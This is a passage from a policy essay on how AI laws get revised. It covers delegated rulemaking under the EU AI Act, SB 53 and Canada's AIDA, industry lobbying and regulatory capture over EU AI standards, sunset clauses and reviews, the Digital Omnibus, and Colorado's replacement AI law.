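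Under SB 53, the elected legislature makes every change to these definitions, which largely answers the democratic objection but makes updates slower and less certain. In advising on updates, the department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, but legislators may ignore its advice. SB 53 does delegate a narrower decision to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent, and developers can then follow those instead. This power resembles the Commission's new power over product law, but it covers only one kind of duty.

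### Canada's unwritten definition

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, left far more to later decisions. Most of its duties applied to "high-impact systems", which the bill defined only as systems that met criteria the cabinet would have set later by regulation. Members of Parliament were therefore debating fines of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever was higher, without knowing which companies might have to pay them.

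Critics called the bill an empty shell and objected that the official in charge of enforcement would work for the minister responsible for promoting the industry. In late 2023 the government proposed to name seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, though the cabinet could still have changed the list. The bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Because it also contained a disputed privacy law, we can't conclude that it failed because of delegation.

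The Canadian case only partly fits the claim that delegation empowers the unelected, because Canadian cabinet ministers are nearly always elected members of Parliament. But there was no public debate before the vote on the bill's main question, which systems count as high-risk. The EU's legislators debated that question when they wrote the first high-risk list themselves, and they let the Commission revise the list afterwards.

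### Vetoes, public comment and inaction

Defenders of delegation reply that legislatures can still block rules they dislike. This is truer in the EU than in the United States. Either the Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act on its own, although few objections succeed. The US Supreme Court banned vetoes by a single chamber in 1983, so Congress can cancel an agency's rule only by passing a measure through both chambers, which the President can then veto. The President is unlikely to support the measure if the agency was carrying out the administration's policy.

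Agencies often consult more openly than legislatures do. A US agency must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency doesn't. Congress can pass a statute overnight without inviting comments. The European Commission normally publishes draft delegated acts for four weeks of feedback, but has no general duty to answer each serious objection. Comments improve a rule and expose weak reasoning, but they do not replace a vote, especially since companies have more time and money to write them than most citizens do.

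The strongest reply is that leaving a rule alone has no clear mandate either. When Parliament and Council approved the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2024, they chose it for the hardware and algorithms of that time. If the threshold stays the same while computing gets cheaper, the rule will cover companies that nobody voted to include. Legislators who leave it unchanged may accept the wider coverage, or they may not have noticed it.

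A deadline makes inaction easier to challenge. An EU law on biocides gave the Commission until December 2013 to adopt delegated acts setting criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. A government could bring a similar case if the Commission misses its August 2027 deadline for the acts on overlapping product rules. Suing over the compute threshold would be harder, because the Commission must update it only "when necessary".

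## Who shapes revisions, and whether they loosen the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Two works explain why this might happen. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organise more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler treated regulation as something an industry acquires and uses for its own benefit.

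Suppose that weakening a testing requirement would save five AI developers €10 million each and cost 50 million people €2 each. The public would lose €100 million in total, and the developers would gain €50 million. Yet each developer could sensibly spend millions on lobbying for the change, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to oppose it for the sake of €2.

Repeated revision may make this imbalance worse. If following one revision properly costs €200,000, a consumer group with €1 million a year can follow five, while a large developer can follow them all. Agencies also need information that developers hold, such as how much computing power a new model used and what it can do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that make an industry prone to capture, and the AI industry meets all three.

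Older evidence from US agencies supports the worry. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 public comments with the final text of about 30 federal rules. Agencies tended to change their rules toward what business commenters wanted, but not toward what other commenters wanted.

Some scholars doubt that revision makes lobbying worse. Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, expects less intense lobbying when a rule must come up for another vote, because the losers know they will get a second chance. Even if each round is less intense, several rounds could still produce more lobbying in total than a single vote would. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and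 that many other groups could try to sway an AI regulator. Lawyers, media companies and health care providers all have reasons to want AI held back.

### What AI policy experts reported

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, most of them in the United States. They showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

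| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the form of capture Stigler's theory is best known for. One former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, where they know more than anyone else. Updates to adaptive rules consist largely of such details.

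Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. None of the interviewees then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, and no US rules on such models were yet in force. The interviews therefore show which channels of industry influence worry informed outsiders, but not how much any channel changed a rule.

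Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) call capture an emergency in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, but say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. A count from news stories also depends on what journalists choose to cover.

### Who writes the EU's AI standards

JTC 21, a committee of two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the harmonised standards for the AI Act. The two bodies publish no list of its members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

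In January 2025, the European Commission told the group that industry still made up the majority. But in February 2026, citing a questionnaire that the committee had launched in March 2025, the Commission said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample count as independent, industry's share falls from 55 to 38 per cent. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is more accurate.

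The numbers also leave out some of the ways companies gain influence. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Drafting often starts from a blank page, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft.

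Other groups have some influence too. An association of small businesses leads the working group drafting the risk management and quality management standards. The EU pays consumer, environmental and trade union organisations to take part in standard-setting, although the trade unions' grant averages only €366,000 a year and covers standards of every kind.

The European Commission has also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, did not meet the Act's requirements for quality management, partly because it uses a different concept of risk. Large companies probably wanted the opposite ruling, since the committee's chair says global companies prefer European standards that stay close to international ones. A captured Commission would be unlikely to rule this way, although the ruling left the drafting to the same committee.

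Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the committee's secrecy to the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates EU institutions. In a decision of 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration. But two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made.

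### Access to the drafting of the general-purpose code

Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models, and about 1,000 participants could comment (Euronews, 2025). The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had better access than everyone else. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists "provider workshops" as a separate channel for feedback, which confirms part of this. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

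Some of this inequality comes from the AI Act itself, which gives civil society only a supporting role in drafting codes. But the companies did not get everything they wanted. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said providers had won "important concessions" but that the final code kept important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Meta refused to sign the code.

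### Telling capture from ordinary influence

Regulators have to talk to the companies they regulate, so access alone does not prove capture. In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss say that anyone alleging capture must give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry sought this shift and plausibly caused it.

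Suppose an agency meets with developers and then raises a compute threshold tenfold, exempting a dozen models from safety testing. If the developers supplied test results showing that those models were harmless, and outside researchers could repeat the results, this was ordinary influence. If the meetings were private and produced no new evidence, and the agency's own tests had found serious risks, capture would be the better explanation.

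By this test, neither the standards nor the code is a proven case of capture. Campaigners have good evidence that companies had more people or better access and asked for weaker terms. They have less evidence about what the text would have contained without the lobbying, or whether each change harmed the public. Publishing successive drafts, the comments on them and the reasons for each change would make the question easier to answer.

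Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which makes a rule less useful but still worth having. The risk of weak capture is a reason to improve how a law is updated, but it does not by itself justify a decision to stop updating it.

### Why an expiry date helps a rule's opponents

In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the main reason to expect sunset clauses to loosen rules. Passing any law is hard, so those content with the default outcome have an advantage. Under a sunset clause, a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it, so its opponents have that advantage.

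An expiry date can make a safety rule much less likely to survive, even when support for the rule is the same. Suppose the House, the Senate and the President must each approve the rule's renewal, and each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The rule then has a 51 per cent chance of being renewed (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the rule had no expiry date, its opponents would need all three to approve a repeal. With a 20 per cent chance at each, their chance of success would be less than 1 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

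The example exaggerates the gap, because the three decisions are rarely independent. If the House, Senate and President always agreed, the chance of renewal would be 80 per cent and the chance of repeal 20 per cent. But even a popular rule is at risk if it must be renewed repeatedly. If the three decisions were independent, it would survive three renewals in a row only about 13 per cent of the time.

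### Why tax breaks get renewed

Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that expiry dates also encourage lobbying, because the constant threat of expiry lets members of Congress extract more campaign donations and other benefits from interest groups. Congress had scheduled 69 tax provisions to expire in 2010, compared with 18 in 1990. It created the tax credit for business research as a temporary measure in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015.

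Expiring tax breaks tend to survive because the companies that benefit from them are well organised and lobby for renewal. With a safety rule, the well-organised companies usually bear the cost, while the people it protects are scattered. The record on tax breaks therefore supports the claim that sunset clauses encourage lobbying, but it is poor evidence that a safety rule with such a clause would be renewed.

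Two laws mentioned in Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) fit this pattern. In 1994, Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. In 2006, Congress did renew most of the USA PATRIOT Act's expiring surveillance powers, which the government itself wanted to keep.

### The case for expiry dates

Gersen nevertheless recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks. Legislators who act early know little, and an expiry date forces them to decide again when they know more. Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on US army funding in the same way, arguing that Congress would have to justify a standing army again each time the funding expired.

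Gersen also notes that a temporary law may be easier to pass, which could let bad laws through but could help a good safety rule. Suppose a permanent rule has a 30 per cent chance of passing and a temporary one 60 per cent. If the temporary rule then has a 51 per cent chance of renewal, it has a 31 per cent chance of being in force after its first term, about the same as the permanent one, and is twice as likely to protect people during that term. Kysar presumes against temporary laws, but less strongly for emergencies and experiments, and early AI rules arguably count as experiments.

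Romano thinks US financial regulation has the opposite bias. Congress passes major laws after a crisis, with little information, and then finds them hard to repeal, so regulation ratchets upwards. Romano recommends sunset clauses as the remedy and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as an example of the problem. Four years after Congress passed it, agencies had missed 45 per cent of their deadlines and finished only about half of the rules it required.

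Romano takes such delays as a sign that Congress may have delegated a badly designed task, but also blames them on intensive lobbying. If companies can delay a rule, and the delay then counts against the rule at renewal, a sunset clause rewards them for delaying it. Rules are also loosened more often than the ratchet theory suggests. In 2018 Congress exempted many mid-sized banks from Dodd-Frank's stricter supervision, and it didn't need a sunset clause to do so.

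### What happened under sunsets and reviews

The longest record comes from US states. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states adopted such laws, which mostly set expiry dates for agencies and licensing boards. About a dozen states had repealed or suspended theirs by 1990. The laws did not lead to widespread deregulation. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons's *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation.

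That may count against the critics less than it seems to, because licences, like tax breaks, have organised defenders. Many licensed workers want licensing to continue because it limits competition.

A federal rule that the US health department adopted in January 2021 would have been a harder test. Most of the department's roughly 18,000 regulations would have expired if officials failed to review them on time, usually every ten years. A protective regulation could have lapsed only because the department was short of staff. Opponents sued, and the department withdrew the rule in 2022 before it took effect, so nobody knows how many regulations would have survived.

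Reviews have often tightened rules, at least for air pollution. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for major pollutants every five years. The agency set an annual limit for fine particles of 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, and cut it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. Some reviews came late or changed nothing, and in 1979 the agency loosened the limit for ozone. In November 2025 the EPA asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit.

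Unlike the AI Act, the Clean Air Act gives its reviews a clear target. The main limits must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the agency may not consider compliance costs when setting them. When researchers found harm at lower concentrations, the agency had a legal reason to tighten the limit, and citizens could sue if it missed a deadline.

### What the Omnibus loosened and tightened

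The Digital Omnibus on AI is the largest revision of the AI Act so far. For the companies it regulates, the main changes were these:

| Loosened | Tightened |
|---|---|
| High-risk rules start 16 months later for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for AI in regulated products | New ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material |
| More existing systems escape the high-risk rules, because the cut-off date moved too | New ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people who have not consented |
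| Fewer product features count as safety components | |
| Lighter duty to train staff | |
| Some small-business concessions extended to small mid-caps | |
| Four more months for existing generative systems to mark their output | |

The effect of the changes for machinery and overlapping product laws depends on future delegated acts. The Omnibus loosened the rules more than it tightened them, though its longest delay is temporary and it added bans with no end date.

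Parliament and Council made the package stricter than the Commission's proposal, most visibly by adding the bans. That fits the complaint that unelected officials are more open to industry's requests, although the late standards gave the Commission a separate reason to propose a delay. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that some companies might be slowing the standards bodies on purpose. If so, those companies would have helped to postpone the law itself, but one interview is weak evidence for that.

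The Omnibus is also weak evidence against sunsets and reviews, since Parliament and Council loosened the Act through ordinary legislation.

### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's legislature did much the same. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as those on jobs and loans. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then repealed the Act in May 2026, before it took effect. They replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

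Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the new law narrower but still significant for the systems it covers. Companies must tell people when they use an automated system in such a decision. According to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, they must also explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days and tell the person how to request a human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and individuals cannot sue under it.

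The law's reach depends partly on rules the attorney general is still writing. It covers systems that "materially influence" a decision, and the draft rules of August 2026 offered both a low and a high threshold for material influence. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries have asked the attorney general to reconsider the draft and allow more time. Enforcement has been suspended after the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 Act, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

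SB 26-189 also contains an expiry date that works against the companies. Until 1 January 2030, they get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act, unless the violation was deliberate or repeated. Companies that want to keep this grace period after that date will have to persuade the legislature to renew it.
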